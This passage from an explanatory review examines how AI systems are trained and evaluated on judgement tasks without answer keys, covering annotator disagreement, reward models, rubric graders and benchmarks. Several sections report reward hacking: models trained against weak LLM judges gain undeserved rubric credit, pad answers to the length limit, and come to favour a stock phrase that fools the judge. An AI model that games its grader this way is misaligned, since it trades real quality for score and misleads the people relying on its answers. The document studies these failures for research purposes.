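Another option is to train a model to predict what share of people would choose each label. The model can then distinguish a unanimous verdict from a 60–40 split, which a majority vote hides. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) combined the two approaches to test models on 300 TikTok posts about a German state election. It used majority votes for questions on which annotators mostly agreed, such as whether a post was political. For questions with more disagreement, such as whether a post was intolerant, it compared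 the models' predictions with the distribution of human labels.

Ruiz and colleagues tested two families of models. In both, the largest model recognised political posts about as well as any other, or better, but a medium-sized model came closer to the distribution of human answers on intolerance. They suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them overconfident. The test covers too few posts and models to establish a general pattern, but it shows that a ranking based on consensus labels can change when the scoring takes disagreement into account.

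Estimating a distribution takes many labels per item. With five labels, the estimate of an 80% share is typically off by about 18 percentage points, and with 100 labels by about 4. Gruber et al. (2024) found in *More Labels or Cases?* that a few items with many labels could reveal the pattern of variation reasonably well, but many items with a few labels could not.

A distribution of labels can also be hard to interpret. If 60% of labels are "yes", 60% of people may be certain of that answer, or everyone may be undecided and lean slightly towards it. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests that annotators could give a probability or a range of probabilities instead of a single label, but notes that people find this difficult. The distribution also includes any mistakes, and it describes only the population that the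 annotators came from.

A model can also predict each person's verdict separately. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) takes this approach to hate speech and treats every annotation as a valid personal view. If 80% of people always answer "yes" and 20% always answer "no", such a model can predict every answer correctly given each person's group.

The amount of data needed to learn each person's standard depends on how much the standards have in common. If everyone holds one of 16 known standards, four well-chosen yes-or-no questions may be enough to identify a new person's. If the standards are unrelated, the model has to learn each one separately, so 1,000 people require about 1,000 times as many labels as one person. Developers have to choose whom to ask as well as which items to ask about.

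Treating every annotation as valid ignores mistakes, and the VariErr annotators no longer accepted about 11% of their own reasons. Predicting each person's answer also doesn't settle decisions that affect everyone. A platform can filter each user's feed by that user's own standard, but it has to make a single decision about whether to delete a post for everyone.

Chew and colleagues consider a single label defensible when disagreement comes mainly from difficult items, but recommend predicting distributions or individual verdicts when it comes mainly from stable differences between people. This advice is sensible, but following it properly requires repeated labels from the same people, which few datasets have.

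### Is every ground truth constructed?

In machine learning, the *ground truth* is the set of labels that count as correct. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth is a human construction, because people choose the categories, the measuring instruments and the experts. In one of their examples, a classifier sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. When its developers reduced the types to five, a new classifier reached 92%. Which set of labels is better depends on whether mission planners need the finer distinctions.

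*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, similarly argues that developers shape the ground truth before labeling begins, by choosing the annotators and framing the task.

Högberg and colleagues dispute the claim that experts simply record facts, because medical experts disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier assessments. They accept that more data might improve performance across different settings, but argue that it would not solve the problem because the labels would still depend on people's choices.

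They are right that labels depend on choices, but that doesn't mean there is no independent fact that makes a label correct or incorrect. Another of their examples is a widely used dataset of mushrooms, whose makers put species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class. Högberg and colleagues ask whether this introduced errors. The question makes sense only if a mushroom is edible or poisonous regardless of its label. Similarly, merging the terrain types on Mars changed the classifier's task but not the terrain.

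A label can be wrong even when no independent fact settles the answer. In the VariErr study, annotators rejected some of their own labels by their own standards.

The argument that ground truth is constructed is stronger for tact than for mushrooms, because whether a letter is tactful depends on how people would receive it. The choice of annotators and instructions therefore helps define the learner's target. Högberg and colleagues recommend creating several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. A developer could have one panel of hospice nurses and another of recently bereaved people judge the condolence letters. If a system scores about equally well against both panels, the choice between them matters little for measuring its performance. If the scores differ widely, the developer has to decide whose verdict should count, and collecting more labels from either panel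 won't settle that.

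## How can a system be trained on judgement when nothing can check its answers?

After deciding whose verdict counts, a developer still needs a way to score every answer the system produces in training, and reinforcement learning can involve millions of them. A proof checker can score a proof in seconds, but no program settles whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Developers therefore use substitutes, mainly people's comparisons of pairs of answers and language models that grade answers against written criteria.

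### Verifier's law

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Wei calls this "verifier's law" and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Such a task has five properties:

- Everyone agrees what good solutions are.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
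- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size has all five. A program can check that no hexagons overlap and rank the solutions by the size of the outer hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve system, which proposes solutions and keeps the best, worked on problems like this.

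Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems. Wei also notes that benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, so there is little evidence of how AI does on such tasks. The reasoning behind the law is more persuasive. Training improves a network in many small steps, and fast, accurate scores allow more steps and put more information into each.

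*Benchmarking Real Work* gives two reasons a task can be hard to check: nobody can easily tell whether an answer meets a known goal, or the goal itself is unclear. Wei's example of the first is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test for whether it benefits people in general. The question still has a factual answer, and preparation or patience can make some such checks easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a strategy memo that nobody can assess today may be easy to assess in six months, when its predictions have come true or failed.

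The condolence letter has the opposite problem. It takes a minute to read, and a hundred readers could each read one at the same time, but people don't agree on which letters are good. Until somebody supplies a standard, we can't measure how closely a check follows quality.

A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner contrasts a chemical synthesis, which either works or doesn't but takes a laboratory to test, with a poem that has to meet certain formal constraints. Many different poems could meet them, and it is easy to check whether one does.

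### What comparisons reveal and what they hide

Many people find it easier to choose the better of two letters than to give one letter a mark out of ten. A common training method makes use of this:

1. People read pairs of answers to the same request and choose one from each pair.
2. The developer trains a second network, called a *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
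3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

The usual formula for linking scores to choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. An answer whose score is 1 higher has a 73% chance, and one whose score is 2 higher has an 88% chance. If A beats B 75% of the time, A's score is ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than B's. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody compared them. A limited number of comparisons can therefore place many answers on one scale.

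The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them. Comparisons therefore can't show whether the better of two letters is good enough to send. The size of the difference between two scores depends entirely on how consistently people choose. If every rater finds A very slightly better and always says so, the best-fitting difference is infinite.

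Now suppose that 60% of raters mildly prefer letter A and 40% strongly prefer letter B, perhaps because A contains a remark that hurts people who have recently lost someone. If a mild preference is worth 1 point and a strong one 5, then averaged over all raters, A's supporters contribute 0.6 points and B's contribute 2.0, so B is better by 1.4 points. But if raters only choose the letter they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and scores 0.41 higher than B. The data would be the same if A's supporters had the strong preference and B's had the mild one.

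Inconsistent raters reveal a little more about how strongly they prefer each letter. If each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, A's supporters choose A 73% of the time, while B's supporters choose B 99% of the time. A then wins 44% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores B higher. But if we triple both strengths, from 1 and 5 to 3 and 15, everyone chooses more consistently and A wins 57%. The reward model then scores A higher, although B's average advantage is three times as large. Whether the reward model picks the letter with the higher average depends on how consistently the raters choose.

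(Adding up strengths of feeling is itself a choice. Someone who thinks each person should have one vote would say that A ought to win.)

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this problem in general. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or which instructions they were following. The paper proves that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which is an answer's average share of the vote against the other answers.

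Adding an answer to a Borda count can change which of the other answers comes first. Suppose 60% of raters rank three letters A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Letter A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, for an average of 60%. Letter B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. So B comes first, although most raters prefer A. Without C, which nobody prefers to B, A would come first. Whoever chooses which answers to compare therefore influences the ranking, perhaps without realising it.

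Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. If the range is wide, the developer knows that raters may be applying different standards.

Willison (2024) posted a passage describing reward models of this kind as "just a vibe check", because they score what raters seem to like rather than whether an answer solves the problem. According to the passage, developers also can't train against a reward model for very long, because the language model learns to write answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

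### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer. The idea comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties that distinguish a rubric from an overall mark: it states its criteria in words, organises them, divides them into independent units, and allows each one to be checked separately. In training, the grader is usually a language model, called the *judge*.

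Here is a small rubric for the condolence letter:

- +5: the letter names the person who died.
- +3: it recalls something specific about them.
- +2: it offers a particular kind of help.
- −4: it dwells on the writer's own losses.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula to turn the judge's yes-or-no verdicts into a reward. Ignoring minus signs, the formula adds the weights of the desirable features that are present and the faults that are absent, then divides by the sum of all the weights. Here that sum is 14. A letter that names the person, recalls something about them and doesn't dwell on the writer's own losses scores 12/14, or 0.86. A letter that also offers help but does dwell on those losses scores 10/14, or 0.71. A blank page scores 4/14, or 0.29, because the fault is absent.

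The last criterion settles the three readers' disagreement about a letter, largely in favour of the reader who held that it should never mention the writer's own losses. A rubric has the advantage over comparisons of making such a decision visible, but whoever writes the rubric still makes the decision.

A weighted sum can also give very different answers the same reward. A letter that names the person and does nothing else scores 9/14, and so does one that recalls a memory and offers help but never uses the name. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a method from educational testing. Each criterion has a difficulty and a number for how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones, and the reward is the level of quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts. This raised a small model's average share of satisfied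 criteria by 1.7 percentage points across four collections of questions.

The method assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality. That is reasonable for a chemistry exam, but less so for condolence letters if readers disagree about whether warmth or restraint matters more. The gain is also measured with the same rubric's criteria, so it isn't evidence that the rubric measures the right thing.

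### Training against a rubric

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues tested how far rubric scores drift from quality during training. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was the cheap GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks did not affect training. On answers the model gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

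Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of the criteria the judge had just started crediting that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The most common mistake, at 33% of cases, was to give credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. The cheap judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

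A better judge therefore only partly solves the problem. After a model had medical training with the strong judge, the panel of three models compared its answers with those of the original model. The panel chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

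The likely reason is that listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to criteria that rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. A longer answer can meet more of the criteria for presence, even if it also contains more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation rests on correlations, and they had enough computing power for only one run in each setting.

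The panel's verdict without the rubric may not be more trustworthy than its verdict with it. The panel consists of language models, which agree with human experts on single criteria only about as well as the experts agree with each other. Having doctors read the answers would be a better test of overall quality. Still, the loss of factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

### The choice of judge

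In *Judging the Judges* (October 2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues kept the rubrics fixed and changed only the judge. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model with five different judges and tested them on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. Switching from the worst judge to the best therefore raised the score about as much as training with the worst judge did.

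Training with some judges also led to padded answers. On one set of 1,000 conversations, 97% of answers from the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reached the 4,000-character limit, compared with 4% for the untrained model. With another judge, a length penalty kept answers short without lowering the score.

Averaging two judges didn't help. Models trained with each judge alone scored 0.296 and 0.338, and a model trained with their average scored 0.307. Liu and colleagues raised the score to 0.364 by giving more weight to a judge whose probabilities were concentrated on a single mark and by ignoring answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed.

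That gain on HealthBench needs some caution, because GPT-4o-mini graded the final test and was also one of the two judges in the best ensemble. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, has an answer key, which avoids this problem. There the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference of less than one question on the 99-question test.

A single judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the same judge apply each criterion to the same answer five times. On HealthBench, the verdicts for more than 40% of the criteria were unstable during training. Such a criterion may seem to separate good answers from bad ones when the difference is only noise in the judge's verdicts. Their method compares how much the verdicts vary between answers with how much they vary when the same answer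 is judged repeatedly. It drops a criterion from the reward if the differences between answers are probably mostly noise.

In November, Yin and colleagues reported that the filtered verdicts agreed with three human experts more than 95% of the time for all four judges they tried, on both medical and professional questions, an improvement of 11% to 26% over unfiltered verdicts. The filter also raised the HealthBench score of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 74.3%.

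But stability alone isn't enough. When Yin and colleagues made the judge always choose its most likely output, its verdicts became more consistent, but its agreement with the experts fell by over 15%. Agreement on individual criteria also doesn't show that the list of criteria is complete. The panel in the May experiment could apply the rubrics well but still preferred the untrained model once it stopped using them.

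### Fitting the grader and missing the target

All these methods train the learner to match the grader's verdicts. Suppose the grader is wrong about 10% of letters. A learner that reproduces the grader perfectly is wrong about the same 10%, and training on more verdicts from the same grader only makes a learner reproduce those mistakes more faithfully. Learning theory can guarantee a small error relative to the grader, but it doesn't measure how far the grader's verdicts are from what people wanted.

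Reinforcement learning can make matters much worse, because it makes high-scoring letters more common, including those that score highly by mistake. Suppose one in 1,000 of the original model's letters is poor but contains a stock phrase that leads the judge to score it 1.0, while the rest are good and score 0.9. Someone who tested the judge on these letters would find hardly anything wrong with it.

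Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the model moves away from the original. If β is the weight of the penalty, the model that maximises the reward minus the penalty gives each letter its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The judge's one failure is that it overrates letters containing the stock phrase. With the same judge, only 0.3% of the trained model's letters contain the phrase at β = 0.1, but 96% do at β = 0.01.

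A strong penalty or an early stop limits this damage but also prevents some real improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues decide when to stop by taking answers a model writes when it can see the rubric and measuring how likely it would be to write them without the rubric. During training with the cheap judge, this likelihood stopped rising around when the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's own scores kept going up. The developer can therefore notice the problem without paying for a panel.

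The right remedy depends on how the grader differs from the target. If the judge misapplies a criterion, a better judge helps. If the rubric doesn't penalise false claims, someone has to add a criterion that does. If the bereaved and the nurses want different letters, neither a better judge nor a longer rubric will show which group the letter should please. Fixing any of these problems requires information about the target that the existing grader doesn't supply.

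Sometimes even the person whose judgement counts can't tell whether an answer is right. *my ai model delta compared to christiano* describes a hypothetical AI system that offers a customer a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best choice by the customer's own long-term values. The customer could follow every step and still be unable to verify the proof, because they don't understand their own values well enough to tell whether its assumptions about those values are right.

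### Is judging easier than doing?

The usual reply is that a grader doesn't need to be as good at the task as the system it grades. Toner's examples are a terrible designer who can tell a professional logo from an amateur one, and managers who assess work they couldn't have done themselves. A language model could likewise usefully judge letters that are better than any it can write. According to CeSIA's textbook chapter on overseeing AI systems, supervising tasks too complex for experts to assess is viable only if checking the work is easier than doing it.

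The condition doesn't always hold. Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Also, in the everyday examples, nobody designed the work to fool the person checking it. A manager who can usually spot a bad report might do much worse if shown only those drafts, out of a thousand, that the manager was likely to approve. Training against a fixed judge works rather like this selection, so we would expect the share of undeserved credit to rise, as it did with the cheap judge.

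So judging an ordinary answer can be easier than producing one, while judging answers selected for their high scores is still too hard. Changing the judge or updating the rubric during training should help, because a trick that works on one judge or rubric may not work on the next. How much it helps depends on whether different judges make different mistakes. The two judges in the May experiment made a similar mix of mistakes, which is a reason not to expect too much from combining language models.

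### Does skill carry over from checkable tasks?

Perhaps developers don't need a good grader for every task. They could train mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and hope that the skills help elsewhere. Karpathy argues that improvement on tasks nobody can verify has to come from such generalisation or from weaker methods such as imitation, and that this is why progress is so uneven.

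Toner gives some reasons to expect that skills learned on tasks with automatic checks will carry over to tasks without them. Researchers found that adding computer code to a model's training text improved its reasoning on problems unrelated to code. Models trained to reason about mathematics also learn to detect a mistake and go back, and to break a problem into parts, which is useful in almost any work. In 2025, Toner guessed that automatic checks would cover only a small proportion of what people want from AI, but that the skills learned with them would make small, hand-picked sets of examples enough for many other tasks. This fits the evidence that prior knowledge reduces the number of examples needed to learn a new task.

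Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that progress since then supports this optimism. Todd finds rapid improvement in nearly every field where it has been measured, including law, finance and philosophical argument, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. Todd acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly.

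Developers also train models directly on judgement, so improvement on judgement tasks doesn't by itself show that skill carried over from checkable tasks. Toner gives the example of OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports from web pages. Its skill might have come from earlier training on mathematics and code, or OpenAI might have found a way to grade web research on a large scale. To test whether skill carries over, a developer could train one copy of a model only on checkable tasks, give another copy no such training, and have people compare their work on a task that neither had practised.

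Long delays are an obstacle to direct training in some fields. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out the argument that research taste can't come from model judges or human preferences, because even expert reviewers often can't tell how important an idea will be, and only its effect on the world over time can show that. But the same post also reports a test in which 12 models released over three years each tried to reproduce the same piece of research, and their partial results improved steadily well before any model succeeded. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have had nothing to grade. So a task can look uncheckable partly because models are still bad at it.

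## How well do current systems do on tasks without an answer key?

Tasks that are hard to check are also hard to test. Without a list of right answers, evaluators need something else to compare a system's work with. They mainly use one of these:

- Experts' preferences. Hospice nurses choose between pairs of condolence letters, and the system tries to predict their choices. The test shows whether the system could stand in for the nurses, but when the two disagree, it doesn't show who is right.
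- Blind comparison of finished work. A system and a person each write a letter, and readers choose one without knowing who wrote which. The test shows whose letters readers like better, but readers can miss faults, such as a false claim in a long report.
- Later results. A scientist's choice of experiment can be scored once the experiment has run. Nobody's opinion is needed, but the result has to arrive soon enough and depend more on the judgement than on luck or other causes.

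A later result, such as book sales, can be a misleading measure of quality. Todd reports that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and that these books bring in about 10% of revenue. On average, they therefore earn less than half as much as other books, but price and marketing could explain the gap as well as quality could.

### Predicting what experts prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart while strongly confident about both.

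Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the other 18 models did no better than chance.

Even the 60% could be luck. A model with firm preferences unrelated to the researchers' would usually score between about 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 such models would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. These gains make luck less likely, although both versions use the same pairs.

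The human figure should also be interpreted carefully, because it comes from pairs selected for clear preferences. Before the discussions and the selection, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Even a perfect judge wouldn't score 100% on the final pairs. If each researcher independently picks the better proposal with the same probability, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would match about 87% of the labels.

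Models also do worse than people at assessing arguments. Todd describes LMCA, a collection of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety that both experts and models have scored. The models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts' over three years, and on the current trend they would match them in the first half of 2028. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also fell short of humans on a similar test in METR's November 2026 update.

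### Comparing finished work

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers work from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's finished work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9%. Human graders agreed with each other about 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them about 66% of the time.

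Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, for example, it would score 55%. The tasks also come with full instructions and call for a single finished product, so the score is weak evidence of how well a model can find out what a client wants or revise a draft.

Readers can be easier to please than professionals. Todd cites a 2026 New York Times quiz in which readers preferred AI-generated text to passages by famous authors, including Ursula Le Guin, more than half the time. This is good evidence about what the quiz-takers enjoyed, but not about whether a model could write a good novel.

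METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its own researchers scored the designs on whether they found them useful. According to Newsroom America, the researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful.

### Code that passes the tests

Programming has a partial answer key, since software tests can check a program automatically. But the people who maintain a program also care whether others will be able to read and extend it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much difference this makes.

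SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each one, a model must write a code change that passes the project's tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers weren't told who had written each change.

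The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of that figure. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this scale, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points lower on average than the score from the tests. The reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

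Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem, so the tests had missed real faults as well as style problems.

The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be quite different for current models.

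Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests for one particular change, and these tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found this on only one of 27 problems in a small check. For these models and projects, at least, the tests were much more often too lenient.

### Scoring judgement by its results

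*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses later results to measure how well models design experiments. It contains eight AI research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports back, so the tested model's programming skill makes little difference. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip.

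There is no list of the right experiments to run, but the final product gets a numerical score. The human baseline comes from 24 experts. At least two worked on each problem, and only the best attempt counts. A model that takes 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight problems and the results varied greatly between them. The comparison favors the experts in one respect, because it compares a model's average over six attempts with the best expert's result. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

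The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But if we ignore computing time and judge only the final product's quality, the doubling time is 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching a good result, while the quality of their best results has improved more slowly.

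The experts were still better at some things. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results vary when the same experiment is repeated, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models are also weak at predicting results. When asked to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from earlier results in the same series, the best models have closed only about half the gap between using the last score as the prediction and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows.

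Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most adjusted or combined known methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did the experts' submissions, so models and people didn't differ in this respect on these problems.

Todd cites TasteVal as evidence of rapid progress in research taste. It is good evidence for one part of research taste, but Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick and reliable scoring. To see how much this matters, they withheld the scoring method, which real research often lacks, on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, the drops could be due to chance. The experts also had the scoring method, and might have slowed down just as much without it.

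### Designing experiments and choosing projects

The results on TASTE and TasteVal seem to conflict, because models perform close to chance on TASTE but better than experts on TasteVal. The use of newer models explains only part of this difference. Opus 5 roughly matches the best expert attempts on those four TasteVal problems, but its performance on TASTE can't be distinguished from chance.

TasteVal and TASTE measure different skills. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) distinguishes strategic research taste from tactical research taste, which it describes as choosing how to climb the mountain. TasteVal tests tactical taste. It gives the model a problem and a score after every attempt, so a bad idea wastes a few hours. TASTE is closer to a test of strategic taste. The model has to judge from a written plan whether a project of several months is worth starting, and it gets no feedback.

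The evidence supports the claim that AI systems lag on judgement when they assess arguments or choose research projects, but not when they design experiments that produce a score within hours.

### Is judgement improving more slowly?

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of progress on checkable tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. It also reports that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

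The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3.

The models tested on TASTE came out between about October 2025 and August 2026. With a doubling time of 131 days, time horizons would have grown roughly fivefold in that period, but all but one of the models were indistinguishable from chance on TASTE. TASTE is too small to detect slow progress, since telling a model that is right 55% of the time from one that guesses takes about 400 pairs, more than four times as many as it has.

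A pass mark can hide progress as well. Suppose a piece of work is useful only if it meets 14 requirements, and a model meets each one independently 80% of the time. Only 4% of its attempts will be useful. If the model improves to 95% on each requirement, 49% will be useful. Someone who counts only useful attempts would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump.

Something like this happened in the test where 12 models tried to reproduce the same research, a 2018 experiment on debate between AI systems. In it, a small network has to name a handwritten digit after seeing only six of its pixels. Two players take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each plans its moves with a search procedure. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave every model three attempts.

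GPT-4 built neither the network nor the game correctly. One of o1's attempts included a real search and debate. Attempts by o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate. Most attempts by GPT-5 and later models succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6. Hardly any attempt before GPT-5 would have passed if graded as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

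This is only one task, and it has a definite solution that was published years ago. It shows that a pass mark can hide progress, but not whether this is happening with choosing research projects. METR's researchers rejected every test that a model designed, and those designs may have been nearly good enough or hopeless.

Todd reports that GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a demanding legal benchmark in March 2026, and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd also argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. LMCA is an example of the difference, because models are behind the experts but steadily catching up.

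The rate of improvement may also differ. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify. In the code study, maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. METR treats this as weak evidence because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points when only the leading models of their time are included, and is then well within the margin of error.

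*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the difference to real work being far messier than benchmarks. The mess includes things other than judgement, such as unclear instructions, so these ratios don't measure how far judgement lags.

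### Ability, measurement or standards

When a model scores below the experts, it may be worse at the task, the test may be measuring something else, or the experts may be applying a standard that the model has no information about. The studies contain evidence for each explanation.

Some of the failures show a lack of ability by any standard. In TASTE, reversing the order in which a model saw two proposals changed the probability it gave to one of them by as much as 25 percentage points. No view about what makes good research could justify that, or justify treating a result as an improvement without checking whether it is larger than the usual variation between runs.

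Another part of the gap in TASTE comes from showing models the prompt that each proposal answers, such as a request for research on a particular weakness in safety tests. Models focus on how well a proposal answers its prompt, even though the instructions tell them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared the same prompt. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three more correct choices.

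Judgments also depend on the evaluators' standards. The researchers initially agreed with each other barely more often than chance, and recordings of their discussions suggest why. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of earlier work. Discussion can correct these mistakes. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no further evidence about the proposal would settle. The maintainers rejected 32% of human changes that their own projects had once accepted, which also suggests that standards vary, although they judged most of the human changes to be nearly ready.

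The largest category of disagreement, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models. Those disagreements can be settled only by doing the research. Carrying out a sample of the proposals would show whether the researchers' favourites produce better results than the models' favourites. If they don't, a model that scores 60% on TASTE may be no worse at choosing research than one that scores 77%.

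## Do the hardness results show that human-level ability cannot be learned from data?

Models still do worse than experts at assessing arguments and choosing research projects. If learning human behaviour were as hard as breaking a good cipher, no realistic amount of training would close such gaps. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that learning human behaviour is intractable. They accept that the mind is a form of computation, so they think a program with human-like behaviour exists, but they deny that anyone can find it in practice by learning from data.

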